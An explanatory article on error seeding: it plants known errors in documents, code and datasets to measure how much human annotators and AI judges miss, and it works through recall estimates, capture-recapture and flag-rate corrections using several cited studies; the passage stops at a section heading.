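# Measuring What Human Annotators and AI Judges Miss by Planting Known Errors and Patterns

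## Why agreement between reviewers cannot show what they all miss

Error seeding measures how much a reviewer overlooks. An experimenter plants errors in a document, dataset or computer program, records where they are, and gives the material to a reviewer who has not seen the record. If the reviewer finds 60 of 100 planted errors, that is evidence that the reviewer also finds roughly 60% of real errors of the same kinds. The reviewer may be a person, such as an annotator who labels data or a radiologist who reads scans, or an AI judge. An AI judge is a language model that reads the output of a person or another system and reports whether it is acceptable and what is wrong with it.

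People who run labelling projects check their reviewers more often by comparing them with one another than by planting known errors. High agreement rules out some problems, such as vague instructions or careless clicking, but it cannot reveal an error that every reviewer missed, because they all agree in that case too.

Recall, which medicine calls sensitivity, is the share of the items truly present that a reviewer finds. Calculating it requires a complete list of those items. Researchers usually use a reference list made by earlier human labellers, called "ground truth" or "gold labels", which contains only what those labellers noticed.

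### Two annotators who agree on everything

Suppose two annotators, Ann and Ben, each check 200 meeting summaries against the recordings. Forty contain one error each and the other 160 are clean. Prevalence, the share of items that contain what the reviewers are looking for, is 20%.

In 30 of the faulty summaries, the writer got something wrong, such as a date or a sum of money. These errors are commissions, which add or alter content, so a reader can point to the wrong words. In the other ten, the writer left out a decision made at the meeting. These errors are omissions, and because they leave no text to point to, a reader can catch them only by knowing from the recording what the summary should include.

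Ann flags all 30 commissions and none of the omissions. She also flags two clean summaries because she mistakes a fair paraphrase for an error. Ben flags the same summaries as Ann. They agree on all 200 summaries, so Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement beyond chance, is at its maximum of 1. The table scores Ben once against Ann's labels and once against the truth, which nobody has in real work.

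| Measure | Ben against Ann's labels | Ben against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (errors found, of errors present) | 32 of 32 (100%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| Precision (flags that point at something real) | 32 of 32 (100%) | 30 of 32 (94%) |
| False-alarm rate (clean summaries wrongly flagged) | 0 of 168 (0%) | 2 of 160 (1.3%) |
| Apparent prevalence | 32 of 200 (16%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Recall on omissions alone | no omissions on the list | 0 of 10 (0%) |

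Every figure in the middle column is wrong, but some are easier to correct than others. A sceptical manager can find the two false alarms by reopening the 32 flagged summaries. The manager can find the omissions only by reopening the 168 unflagged summaries and checking them in a way that Ann and Ben did not. Many projects send disagreements to a third person, but that does not help here because Ann and Ben agreed on every summary.

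Even Ben's true recall of 75% does not show that he finds every error of commission and no errors of omission. That average would mislead a client who mainly wants to know whether the summaries record the decisions. A blind spot is a class of items on which a reviewer's recall is near zero, or far below their recall on other classes, and stays that low when the review is repeated.

An incomplete reference also penalises anyone who does better than the people who made it. Suppose a third reviewer, Carla, finds all forty errors and flags nothing else. Measured against Ann's labels, her recall is 94%, because she did not repeat Ann's two false alarms, and her precision is 75%, because the ten errors Ann missed are counted as Carla's false alarms. These scores rank Carla below Ben, even though she made no mistakes.

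Published data contains a case close to Carla's. REBEL is a large dataset for training programs to extract facts from text, and it pairs each text with a list of the facts the text is supposed to state. In *Exploiting Asymmetry for Synthetic Training Data Generation*, Josifoski, Šakota and colleagues (2023) had annotators write down the facts actually stated in 50 of the test texts. Only 29% of those facts were on REBEL's lists, so if a program extracted every fact correctly, about 70% of its correct answers would be marked wrong. A mix of heuristics produced the lists, so the case is no evidence about what human labellers overlook, but it gives an idea of how incomplete a widely used reference can be.

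### Random misses and systematic ones

How much a second reader helps depends on why the first one missed errors. If Ann's ten misses had been lapses of attention, each of the forty errors would have had a one in four chance of slipping past her. If the same were true of Ben, independently, both would miss a given error one time in sixteen, so together they would miss two or three of the forty on average. A third such reader would bring the expected number below one. In the actual case, readers with Ann's habits all miss the same ten omissions, so adding more of them doesn't reduce the number.

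Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, devised a way to tell the two situations apart. They asked volunteers to look for a letter T among Ls and showed every display twice, in shuffled order. Call the miss rate on the first showing P₁, the miss rate on the second P₂, and the share of targets that a person missed both times P₁₂. If misses are random (the paper's word is stochastic), P₁₂ should equal P₁ × P₂. If they are systematic (deterministic), so that the same person misses the same target every time, P₁₂ should equal the smaller of P₁ and P₂. A value in between means a mixture, and the share of targets that the person cannot find on either showing is

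d = (P₁₂ − P₁P₂) / (1 − P₁ − P₂ + P₁₂).

Someone who misses 20% of targets on each showing would miss 4% of them twice if the misses were purely random, and 20% twice if they always missed the same targets. If the observed figure is 10%, the formula gives a d (the share of targets always missed) of about 8.6%, and a random miss rate of 12.5% on the rest.

When the letters were white on a plain grey background, the systematic share of misses was not distinguishable from zero. The researchers then put letters of varying greyness on a noisy background meant to resemble a mammogram, and the misses became a mixture of random and systematic ones. More of the systematic misses were of faint letters, while misses of clearly visible letters stayed largely random. The same people doing the same task can therefore be careless about one kind of target and nearly blind to another, and a single overall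 miss rate does not separate the two.

This experiment compares each person with themselves, so it doesn't test whether someone else would have caught what that person reliably missed. Often someone else will. In the example of Ann and Ben, the problem is a habit they share, perhaps because they had the same training or read the same instructions.

Changing how a person searches can reduce systematic misses. In the 2024 experiments, a yellow box around every letter, target or not, reduced misses, mostly the systematic ones. A dot that jumped around the display and a frame that swept across it didn't help. Li, Wolfe and Hulleman (2025), in *Errors in visual search*, repeated the box test with an eye tracker. The boxes helped only with the faintest targets, mainly because people looked at places they had previously skipped.

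This test is hard to apply to ordinary work. P₁₂ counts the targets that a person missed twice, and the researchers could count them because they had placed every T themselves. When a radiologist overlooks the same tumour in two readings of a scan, the readings agree, so comparing them doesn't reveal the miss.

### An audit of clinicians' own notes

Ann and Ben are invented, but the notes doctors write after seeing a patient are a real example of a reference that fell short. Several companies now sell software that drafts these notes from a recording. The standard test uses a clinician's note on the same consultation as the answer key and compares the software's draft with it.

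Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, wanted such a key for a study of AI judges and decided to check it first. They used PriMock57, a public collection of 57 recorded consultations between British clinicians and actors playing patients, and 48 simulated American outpatient visits from ACI-Bench, another public collection. A language model extracted a list of facts from each transcript, and three further model calls criticised the list. The team dropped consultations whose lists failed these checks, leaving 53 from PriMock57 and 45 from ACI-Bench. A model then compared each clinician's note with the transcript and the list, under instructions not to penalise valid paraphrase. It graded discrepancies as material if they could change the patient's understanding or the treatment.

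All 53 PriMock57 notes and all 45 ACI-Bench notes had at least one material discrepancy, with averages of 10.7 and 7.1 per note. Missing facts were the largest class in both collections, with 310 of the 566 material discrepancies in PriMock57 and 185 of the 320 in ACI-Bench. The rest were plain errors, statements the transcript didn't support, and what the paper calls hardened uncertainty, as when a doctor says he thinks the patient has a small contusion and the note records a definite diagnosis.

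The 100% figure is weak evidence of oversight, and Fox and colleagues themselves prefer to rely on the density of discrepancies. One model did the final audit, using a strict standard. PriMock57's notes are terse case summaries by design, which inflates the count of missing facts, and a doctor may legitimately leave facts out of a concise note. The model also listed many more required facts than humans did, averaging 42.4 per consultation, against 24.1 in lists that human authors wrote for consultations they had scripted themselves. The research team builds evaluation tools commercially, and the only clinician from outside the team checked the severity scale, not the discrepancies.

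The team could test the extraction step on 30 scripted consultations, for which the human scriptwriters had listed the facts a complete note must contain. Working from the transcripts alone, the model recovered 646 of the 650 listed facts. It also found 13 important facts that the lists lacked, spread across 7 of the consultations. Most were advice about when to seek further help, or symptoms that the patient had denied having and whose absence mattered for the diagnosis. Brevity can explain what a short clinical note leaves out, but it cannot explain these gaps, because the scriptwriters were trying to make complete lists about conversations they had invented. Thirteen is a small number, and a model decided which facts counted as important, but this is the better evidence that people who try to list everything still leave things out.

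In the same study, two language models rated how serious each of 171 possible errors was and agreed barely better than chance (kappa 0.18). After the researchers wrote out a grading scale, two models agreed far better (kappa 0.66), though the comparison is loose because the pair of models and the set of items also changed. Both models also graded more severely with the scale than without it. A shared instruction can thus raise agreement while pushing everyone in one direction, and kappa does not measure whether that direction is right.

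An audit adds one more reviewer. It can prove that a reference is incomplete by naming a fact the reference lacks, but it cannot prove that the corrected version is complete, because the auditor may have a blind spot too.

### Putting the errors in first

Planting avoids this problem by starting with a list of known errors. The experimenter chooses an error, records its nature and location, and only then puts it into the material. Such an error is called a planted item, while an error that arose in ordinary work is called a natural error. Suppose Ann and Ben's manager picks twenty summaries, deletes one decision from each, and slips them into next week's pile. Ann finds none of the twenty deletions. The manager now knows about Ann's blind spot, without needing to know about the ten omissions in the first batch or whether the twenty summaries contained other errors.

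The idea came from air defence. SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, was the American network of radars and computers that watched for Soviet bombers during the Cold War. Its operators watched screens through long shifts in which almost nothing happened, and simulated targets kept them alert. R. F. Martina, a senior test director, recalls in *Stories about SAGE* that the engineers who tested the system's sectors introduced the practice of mixing simulated inputs with live data.

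Gerald Weinberg brought the practice to software in *The Psychology of Computer Programming*. (*RISE* (2012), a review of the book, dates it to 1971; some accounts say 1970.) His main worry was overconfidence. He proposed that a system insert random errors into a program and hide their location from the programmer, who would then know that there were errors to find and that he had not made them. Weinberg also saw that the rate at which a programmer found the known errors could be used to estimate how fast he was removing the unknown ones. He called the technique bebugging, and it became popular in software testing during the 1970s. Harlan Mills of IBM developed "fault seeding", or "error seeding", which estimates the number of faults in a program; *Software Quality* cites his 1972 technical report for it.

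Weinberg admitted a weakness from the start. A simulated aircraft on a radar screen looks very much like a real one, but he did not think anyone could imitate real programming errors that well.

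## How to estimate the number of missed errors

Weinberg's doubt matters because the usual estimate of missed errors works only if planted errors are as hard to catch as real ones. *A Survey of Software Reliability Modeling and Estimation* (Farr, 1983) sets out the calculation for Mills's error seeding. Suppose an experimenter plants S errors in a program. Testers find s of them, along with n unplanted errors that checking confirms are real.

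The share s/S estimates the testers' recall. If they found the same share of the natural errors, then n is s/S of the natural total, and that total is about

N̂ = nS/s,

where the hat marks an estimate. Testers who find half of the planted errors and 12 natural ones would estimate 24 natural errors, with 12 still in the program. Someone has to check the 12, because every false alarm among them adds S/s errors to the total. That is two errors here, and it would be five if recall were 20%.

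### If planted errors are easier to catch

Write r_p for the testers' recall on planted errors and r_n for their recall on natural ones. With N natural errors in the program, the testers find N × r_n of them on average, while s/S comes out close to r_p. The estimate therefore lands near

N × r_n / r_p,

which is the true total only if the two recalls are equal. Suppose the testers catch 80% of the planted errors but only 40% of 100 natural ones. They find 40 natural errors, the formula gives a total of 50, and they believe that ten remain when sixty do.

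The estimate assumes that planted and natural errors are equally easy to find, which Farr calls "an impossible assumption to check", especially late in development. By then testers have removed the easy errors, such as misspelled output, and only subtle ones are left. Planted errors are then likely to be easier to find than the remaining natural ones, which makes the estimate too low. A project can check the assumption only if it also has a good list of natural errors, which a few studies have.

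*Software Testing Models Against Information Security Requirements* (2013), which calls the Mills model the "Labeled Fishes Problem", describes a variant in which testers continue until they find every planted error. This variant also assumes that natural errors are as easy to find as planted ones. For example, testers might find all 19 planted errors and no natural ones. If the program contained one natural error that was as easy to find as the planted ones, it would have had a one in twenty chance of being found last. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that no such error exists. But an error much harder to find than the planted ones could easily remain undetected.

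Chance also pushes the average estimate upward, because the formula divides by s, which is small and varies from one test to the next. Farr cites a warning from Schick and Wolverton that the estimate is close to unbiased only when testers find more than 20 planted errors on average. Duran and Wiorkowski (1981) showed how to calculate correct confidence limits for the estimate, both for a test of fixed size and for one whose length depends on what testers find during it.

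### Estimating class by class

Suppose a reviewer checks a batch of financial reports in which an experimenter has planted 25 arithmetic errors and 25 omissions. She catches 20 of the planted arithmetic errors and 5 of the planted omissions. She also finds 8 arithmetic errors and 4 omissions that were already in the reports.

| Class | Planted errors caught | Recall (95% interval) | Natural errors found | Estimated natural total (95% interval) |
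|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 20 of 25 | 80% (59–93%) | 8 | 10 (8–14) |
| Omissions | 5 of 25 | 20% (7–41%) | 4 | 20 (6–65) |
| Sum of the two classes | | | 12 | 30 (14–66) |
| Both classes pooled | 25 of 50 | 50% (36–64%) | 12 | 24 (15–39) |

Pooling gives 24 because the planted errors are a different mix from the natural ones. Half of the planted errors are omissions, compared with about 20 of the 30 natural errors. The annotator catches 50% of the planted errors and 12 of the 30 natural errors, or 40%. By the formula above, the pooled estimate should be 30 × 40/50 = 24.

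Separate estimates for each class of error are also more useful to whoever has to fix the reports. The pooled estimate is 12 remaining errors of unspecified type. The separate estimates are 2 arithmetic errors and 16 omissions, so a second pass should look for omissions.

The intervals for the totals use an approximation. The standard error of the natural logarithm of N̂ is about

√[(1 − s/S)(1/n + 1/s)].

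For omissions that is 0.6, so the 95% interval runs from about 6 to 64 (20 divided and multiplied by 3.2). Planting more omissions would narrow it only somewhat. If she had caught 20 of 100 planted omissions, the interval would still run from about 8 to 52, because the estimate extrapolates from only four natural omissions.

The pooled interval, 15 to 39, is narrower than the interval for the sum, 14 to 66, because pooling assumes that recall is the same for both classes. That assumption is very hard to believe when observed recall was 20 of 25 in one class and 5 of 25 in the other.

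### When the reviewer catches none

If the reviewer had caught none of the 25 planted omissions, the formula would divide by zero. Her recall could still be above zero. A reviewer with recall r misses all 25 with probability (1 − r)²⁵, which is 5% when r is 11.3%. Catching none of the 25 would therefore rule out a recall above about 11% with 95% confidence. To rule out a recall above 5%, the experimenter would have to plant 59 omissions and see her miss them all, and ruling out a recall above 1% would take 299.

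An upper limit on recall gives a lower limit on the number of natural errors. Suppose an annotator found 4 natural omissions but none of the planted ones, and the upper limit on her recall is 11.3%. Dividing 4 by 11.3% gives a total of at least about 35 natural omissions. The total has no upper limit, because her recall could be arbitrarily low. If she found no natural omissions either, the data are consistent with any number of them, including zero.

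In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted errors in psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. To estimate how common each type of error is in real papers, he proposed having AI systems report the errors in them, sorting the reports into categories, and weighting each category by the inverse of its recall. If systems catch 10% of some type, he would assume that ten times as many exist as they report. (He writes "the inverse of the false negative rate", but his example uses recall.) This is Mills's estimate applied separately to each type of error. Litvak doubts that it will work yet, because no system caught certain planted omissions, and a recall of zero has no inverse.

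The proposal has other problems even where recall is above zero. His 100 planted errors drew on a taxonomy of 62 categories, averaging fewer than two errors per category, so most of the weights would be guesses. He also didn't measure false alarms, and a weight of ten counts one false alarm as ten errors. Fine categories make pooling less misleading, but each needs enough planted errors, and even two or three dozen is few.

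### Two reviewers and no planted errors

Planting takes work, and there is an older way to estimate a total without it. Let two reviewers search the same document separately. One finds n₁ real errors, the other finds n₂, and m errors are on both lists. If the reviewers work independently and every error is equally easy to catch, the second reviewer should find the same share of the first one's errors as of all errors. So m/n₁ should equal n₂/N, which gives

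N̂ = n₁n₂/m.

Ecologists call this method capture-recapture and its formula the Lincoln-Petersen estimator. They use it to estimate the size of an animal population by marking some animals and counting how many of them turn up in a later catch. *Context Engineering* (2026), a guide to working with AI tools, credits Eick and colleagues with applying the method to software inspections. Mills's method is the same calculation, with the experimenter's record of planted errors in place of the first reviewer's list. The result includes the planted errors, and subtracting them leaves nS/s.

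*Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) points out that once two people have done the review, the estimate needs only three totals: the errors that only the first inspector found, those that only the second found, and those that both found. Software teams have used the estimate to decide when to stop inspecting. The reasoning, as described in *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014), is that many errors found by only one inspector suggest that many more remain, while a large overlap suggests that few do.

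A large overlap can also occur because both annotators miss the same kind of error. Ann and Ben both found the same 30 of the 40 real errors. The formula gives 30 × 30/30 = 30, so they would conclude that they had missed nothing, although both had missed ten omissions in the summaries.

Milder cases go wrong in the same direction. Take the 30 natural errors of the financial reports, with 10 arithmetic errors and 20 omissions, and give them to two independent reviewers who each catch 80% of the arithmetic errors and 20% of the omissions. On average each finds 12 errors. They have 6.4 arithmetic errors and 0.8 omissions in common, which makes 7.2, and 12 × 12/7.2 is 20. The method has lost a third of the errors, although neither reviewer copied the other or was wholly blind to anything. The general result is that the estimate comes out near

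N / (1 + C),

where C is the covariance of the two reviewers' chances of catching each error, divided by the product of their average recalls. C is positive whenever the errors that are hard for one reviewer tend to be hard for the other. In this example it is 0.5.

Reviewers with opposite strengths produce the reverse bias, an overestimate. *Context Engineering* describes two tools, one of which caught almost none of a class of errors that included false citations and arithmetic slips, while the other caught nearly all of them. Together they missed very few of these errors, but the formula would give a far too high total because it divides by the number of errors both tools caught, which was very small.

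Estimating each class of error separately helps here, as it does with planted errors. For the two reviewers above, it correctly gives 10 arithmetic errors and 20 omissions. Some statistical models also allow for errors that are harder to find than others. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) sorts such models into four types, according to whether errors differ in difficulty and whether reviewers differ in skill. In its worked example, six batches of reports contain 12 distinct bugs, seven of which appear in only one batch. A model that allows for both kinds of difference predicts 24 bugs in total.

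All these models extrapolate from errors that somebody found. An error that no reviewer can catch adds nothing to n₁, n₂ or m, so the estimate is the same whether a document contains none of them or a thousand. Planting errors of that class can show that reviewers miss them, but not how many natural ones there are. The advantage of capture-recapture is that it uses natural errors, so nobody has to imitate them. A project that already pays for two reviewers can also plant errors and compare the two estimates. A second AI judge costs much less than the duplicate testing teams that Farr thought few organisations could afford.

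### Correcting a judge's flag rate

Often the question is what share of documents contain an error. Suppose an AI judge flags 20% of them. Some of those flags are false alarms, and some faulty documents escape. If the true share of faulty documents is π, the flag rate f is

f = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity),

where sensitivity is recall and specificity is the share of clean documents that the judge leaves unflagged. Solving for π gives

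π = (f + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If the flag rate is 20%, specificity is 0.95 and sensitivity is 0.60, the true rate is 0.15/0.55, or 27%. If sensitivity is 0.40 instead, the true rate is 0.15/0.35, or 43%.

A planted test can measure both sensitivity, using the documents with planted errors, and specificity, using clean ones. If the planted errors are easier to catch than natural ones, the estimate will be too low. For example, someone using a judge that catches 60% of planted errors but only 40% of natural ones would report 27% when the true figure is 43%.

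Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a paper in the proceedings of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, worked out how to put an interval on the corrected rate. (They estimate the share of correct answers, so their sensitivity is the specificity of this example.) Say the judge has read D documents and that its sensitivity and specificity come from a known faulty and b known clean ones. The standard error of π is then

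√[ f(1 − f)/D + π² × sens(1 − sens)/a + (1 − π)² × spec(1 − spec)/b ] / (sens + spec − 1).

The first term comes from the documents under study, and the others come from uncertainty about the judge. Following Lang and Reiczigel, Lee and colleagues add one success and one failure to each of the two counts used to estimate sensitivity and specificity, and about two of each to the flag count. They also shift the interval's centre slightly. Without these adjustments, the interval is unreliable in small samples.

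Suppose the judge flags 200 of 1,000 documents, catches 30 of 50 planted errors and wrongly flags 5 of 100 clean documents. The best estimate of the true error rate is then 27%, with an interval from 17% to 37%. Using the share of flagged documents as the error rate would give an interval from 18% to 22%, which excludes the best estimate. Judging more documents would hardly narrow the correct interval. Even with an unlimited number, it would run from 18% to 36%, because we would still be uncertain how often the judge misses errors and flags clean documents.

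To shrink it, one needs more planted and clean documents in the right proportion. Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot with about ten documents of each kind to get rough error rates. The number of clean documents for each faulty one should then be about

(1/f − 1) × √[(1 − specificity)/(1 − sensitivity)].

In the example, the rule gives a ratio of 1.4 clean documents to each faulty one, or about 88 clean and 62 faulty out of 150. The rule assumes that the judge is nearly always right, and minimising the standard error directly gives a ratio nearer 1.2. People often use mostly clean documents because they are easy to get, but this wastes effort under either ratio.

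In 10,000 simulated runs at each of 21 accuracy levels, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time, while intervals based on raw judgements almost never did, except at a few levels. A team that can afford a fixed number of human labels can use them to correct the judge, or it can ignore the judge and have people check that many documents. For a judge equally good on sound and faulty answers, the paper's formula implies that the judge must be right more than 85% of the time for correcting it to be the better option, even in the most favourable case. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two AI answers, was good enough, but a judge on AlpacaEval, another benchmark, was. Planting errors changes this comparison because whoever planted them already knows the right answers and doesn't need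 human labels for them.

### Why planted tests need the less precise correction

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue for a different correction, prediction-powered inference, in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. This method starts with the judge's flag rate and subtracts the average amount by which the judge over-flags on a sample that people have also labelled. They prove that in large samples this estimate varies less than the Rogan-Gladen estimate for any imperfect judge that beats chance, and a tuned version does better still.

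The difference can be large. On Chatbot Arena votes, with human labels for a tenth of the comparisons, the average 90% interval from the Rogan-Gladen formula was 0.76 to 0.96 wide, depending on the judge and the pair of models. An interval that wide is nearly useless for a proportion, which must lie between 0 and 1. The tuned method's intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide and still contained the true value about as often as they should.

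Its proof requires the labelled sample to be a random draw from the documents under study. A planted set is not a random draw, because the experimenter chose how many documents would be faulty. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased when the share of faulty documents differs between the labelled set and the real stream. The Rogan-Gladen estimate stays unbiased as long as the judge's error rates on faulty and on clean documents are the same in both. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), which promotes a rival method based on graded scores, tested this separately by varying the share of correct answers in the labelled set. The Rogan-Gladen estimate had an average bias under 0.007, while the paper's own method was off by up to 0.14 in either direction. When the share did not shift, the paper's method needed far fewer labels. Chen and colleagues leave shifts of this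 kind to future work.

For planted data, the Rogan-Gladen formula is the safer choice, although its intervals are wide. A team that can have people label a random sample of real documents should use the tuned method on that sample, and keep the planted errors for finding out what the human labellers miss.

The protection also does not extend to a change in the judge's behaviour. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) studied what happens when a team measures a judge's sensitivity and specificity on one AI model's answers and reuses them for another's. Fiedler summarises a judge by Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one and is zero for a judge that guesses. The formula divides by J, so a small J magnifies any mismatch between the two models. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, one judge had a J of 0.38 on answers by the model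 Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 on answers by Gemma 3. Reusing one set of figures for both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

Fiedler advises reporting J for each model, with an interval, before trusting any corrected figure. For planted tests, this means planting errors in documents from every writer or system being compared.

If a judge's accuracy depends on something visible in each document, such as its length, Lee and colleagues recommend on their conference poster correcting the flag rate within each group of documents and then averaging. This resembles estimating by class, but it can't separate omissions from arithmetic errors, because nobody knows which kind of error a document contains until someone finds it. If the judge names the kind of error it suspects, their version for more than two categories can use those labels. It replaces sensitivity and specificity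 with a table of how often the judge gives each label to documents in each true category. Filling in the table requires planted errors of every kind.

### Threshold and separability

A judge may have low recall because it cannot tell faulty documents from sound ones, or because it tells them apart quite well but flags only the most obvious cases. Signal detection theory distinguishes these possibilities by modeling the judge as giving every document a suspicion score and flagging those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-alarm rate without making the judge better at telling documents apart.

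If the scores of clean and faulty documents follow two bell curves of equal width, the distance between the curves in standard deviations is

d′ = z(recall) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A judge with 60% recall and 5% false alarms has a d′ of 1.9. So does a judge with 85% recall and 20% false alarms. Their recalls are far apart, but they differ only in how readily they flag, and an instruction to be stricter or more lenient might be enough to turn one into the other. Youden's J doesn't remove the effect of the threshold, as it is 0.55 for one of these judges and 0.65 for the other.

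When a judge gives graded scores, the AUC (area under the curve) measures how well those scores separate faulty documents from clean ones, without assuming that the scores follow bell curves. It is the probability that the judge rates a randomly chosen faulty document as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, counting ties as half. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and both judges above would have about 0.91.

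Planting errors also lets the experimenter compare each faulty document with a clean twin, identical except for the planted error. Paired discrimination is the fraction of pairs in which the judge scores the faulty version below its twin, again counting ties as half. Suppose a judge gives five clean documents quality scores of 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and a planted error lowers each score by one point. Paired discrimination is then a perfect 1, but the AUC is only 0.68, because a good document with an error can still outscore a mediocre one without.

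Real documents don't come in pairs that differ only by an error, so this judge would do badly at picking faulty documents out of a mixed pile, whatever its threshold. Its paired score does show that the error affects its scores, which is useful to know before discarding the judge. If paired discrimination is 0.5 for some class of error, the scores carry no information about that class, and moving the threshold won't help.

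### Counting documents, not errors

The intervals so far treat every planted error as an independent trial, but errors in the same document often aren't independent. A tired reader may skim one long report and miss every error in it, and an AI judge may list five problems and stop.

Litvak planted ten errors in each of ten papers. If an AI reviewer catches 70 of 100 such errors and the outcomes are independent, the estimated catch rate has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way. But if the outcomes for two errors in the same paper have a correlation of 0.2, the hundred errors provide only as much information as 36 independent ones (100 / (1 + 9 × 0.2)), and the margin grows to 15 points.

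The usual remedy is the bootstrap. The evaluator draws documents at random from the test set, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the test set, keeps all the errors in each drawn document together, and recalculates recall. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results is the interval. Fiedler applies the same principle to corrected flag rates, resampling the unit that matches the design. He draws the labelled documents separately from the documents under study, and when he compares two models on the same questions, he keeps their answers paired. For paired discrimination, a document and its twin should also stay together.

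The bootstrap is rough with only ten documents, and it fails when the reviewer catches nothing, because every resample also contains no catches and the interval runs from zero to zero. The exact bound still works if documents, rather than errors, are counted as trials. If the 25 missed omissions had been in just five reports, and the reviewer always caught either all or none of the omissions in a report, the test would amount to five trials. Missing all five would rule out only a recall above 45%, while 25 misses in separate reports would rule out any recall above 11%.

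## How planted data are built and checked

All the estimates above rely on the experimenter's list of planted errors, and how reliable that list is depends on how the experimenter made the errors. The experimenter can generate a whole dataset, including its errors, edit a real document, or alter the source from which someone else will write one.

### Generating the whole dataset

Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026), in *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, wanted to test software that looks for wrong numbers in scientific databases. Their own database holds measurements of how strongly crystals respond to light and voltage, which a language model extracts from published papers. The model makes some odd errors. In one entry, it recorded a crystal's coefficient as 110, when ⟨110⟩ was the direction along which the samples had been cut. Nobody has a full list of such errors, so the team couldn't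 calculate recall on the real database and built a fictional one instead.

The dataset contains 400 invented materials, each described by six numbers. A formula turns these numbers into the material's true value and adds a random amount that they don't explain. A program then writes reports of that value with about 10% scatter. The reports are spread unevenly, as in real science, with 54% of the materials appearing in a single report and a few in dozens. Forty percent of the reports also include two other quantities whose product should equal the main value. Finally, the program corrupts records until 15% of them are wrong.

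| Planted error | How the program makes it | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit or scale | Multiplies or divides the value by 10 or 1,000 | 100% |
| Swapped label | Stores one of the two other quantities as the main value | 96–98% |
| Lost context | Raises the value 2.5- to 20-fold, as if someone had measured it under unusual conditions | 96–98% |
| Copied error | Repeats one wrong value in two to four reports on a material | 78% |
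| Invented value | Draws a plausible value from the range across all materials | 68% |
| Misread digit | Swaps a digit for a lookalike or drops the decimal point | 57% |
| Wrong material | Takes another material's value, half the time a similar one's | 55% |

To find these errors, four automatic checks flagged values that were implausibly large or small, contradicted the two other quantities, differed from other reports on the same material, or lay far from the prediction of a model trained on the rest of the data. Together they caught 81% of the errors at 85% precision, averaged over ten generated datasets of about 1,300 records each. They did worst on errors that looked like ordinary values.

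An experimenter who generates all the data can also change one condition and rerun the test. When only 5% of records were wrong, precision fell to 55%, partly because false alarms make up a larger share of the flags when there are fewer errors to find. The prediction check also flagged more of the clean records, rising from 2.5% when 15% of the data were wrong to 4.5% when none were. This is probably because it compares each value's deviation with the typical deviation, which shrinks as the data get cleaner.

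The 81% recall was measured on invented data, and Manoj and colleagues warn against using it to predict recall on a real database. They chose the mix of errors instead of estimating it. If every error were a misread digit or a wrong material, and the rates in the table held, recall would be about 56%. They also made the six descriptors account for most of each material's true value, which favours the prediction check. That check had 84% precision on the invented data, but when it flagged 20 of 232 real records, about half of those were legitimate values.

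### Editing a real document

Researchers often measure a model's mathematical ability with Pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts reaches the right answer, even by a lucky guess. Wen and colleagues (2026) therefore proposed CoT-Pass@k, which counts an attempt only if an AI judge also approves the chain of thought, the written reasoning that leads to the answer. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) tested whether the judge notices when that reasoning is broken.

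The planted data start with 720 solutions with correct answers, which two small Qwen models wrote for competition and exam problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese. A simple program made four corrupted copies of each solution, and the unedited solution served as the clean version for comparison. Three judges read every version three times, and the majority decided. One of them, R1-distill, is the judge that Wen and colleagues used.

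| Version of the solution | Accepted by V4-Flash | Accepted by Qwen3.6 | Accepted by R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number in the middle changed | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Right answer replaced throughout by the same wrong number | 25% | 54% | 62% |

In the second row, V4-Flash rejected 7% of the solutions with a changed number and 7% of their unedited clean twins, so the planted error made no detectable difference. Without the clean twins, the first figure could be mistaken for a recall of 7%. R1-distill rejected 29% of the solutions with a wrong final answer, but it also rejected about 10% of the clean twins, so the planted error doesn't explain the full 29%.

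In the last two rows, V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 accepted solutions with the wrong number throughout more often than solutions with only a wrong final answer, even though the first kind contains more errors. R1-distill did the opposite, but it accepted most wrong answers in both forms. V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 seem to check mainly whether the reasoning and the answer agree. Requiring approval from such a judge changes a model's score little when its answers are mostly right. With 64 attempts per problem, requiring Qwen3.6's approval lowered the scores of an older generation of models by 19.7 points on average, and those of a newer generation by only 4.1. The two generations come from different model families, so this comparison can't isolate the cause.

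We know exactly which characters an edit like this changed, but it is less certain that the change broke the reasoning. Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand that each altered number affected later steps, and a judge that overlooks a wrong number in a side remark has made only a minor mistake. Their conclusion about agreement doesn't depend on whether the edits broke the reasoning, because a wrong final answer is wrong regardless of the steps before it.

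### Planting a false claim in the source

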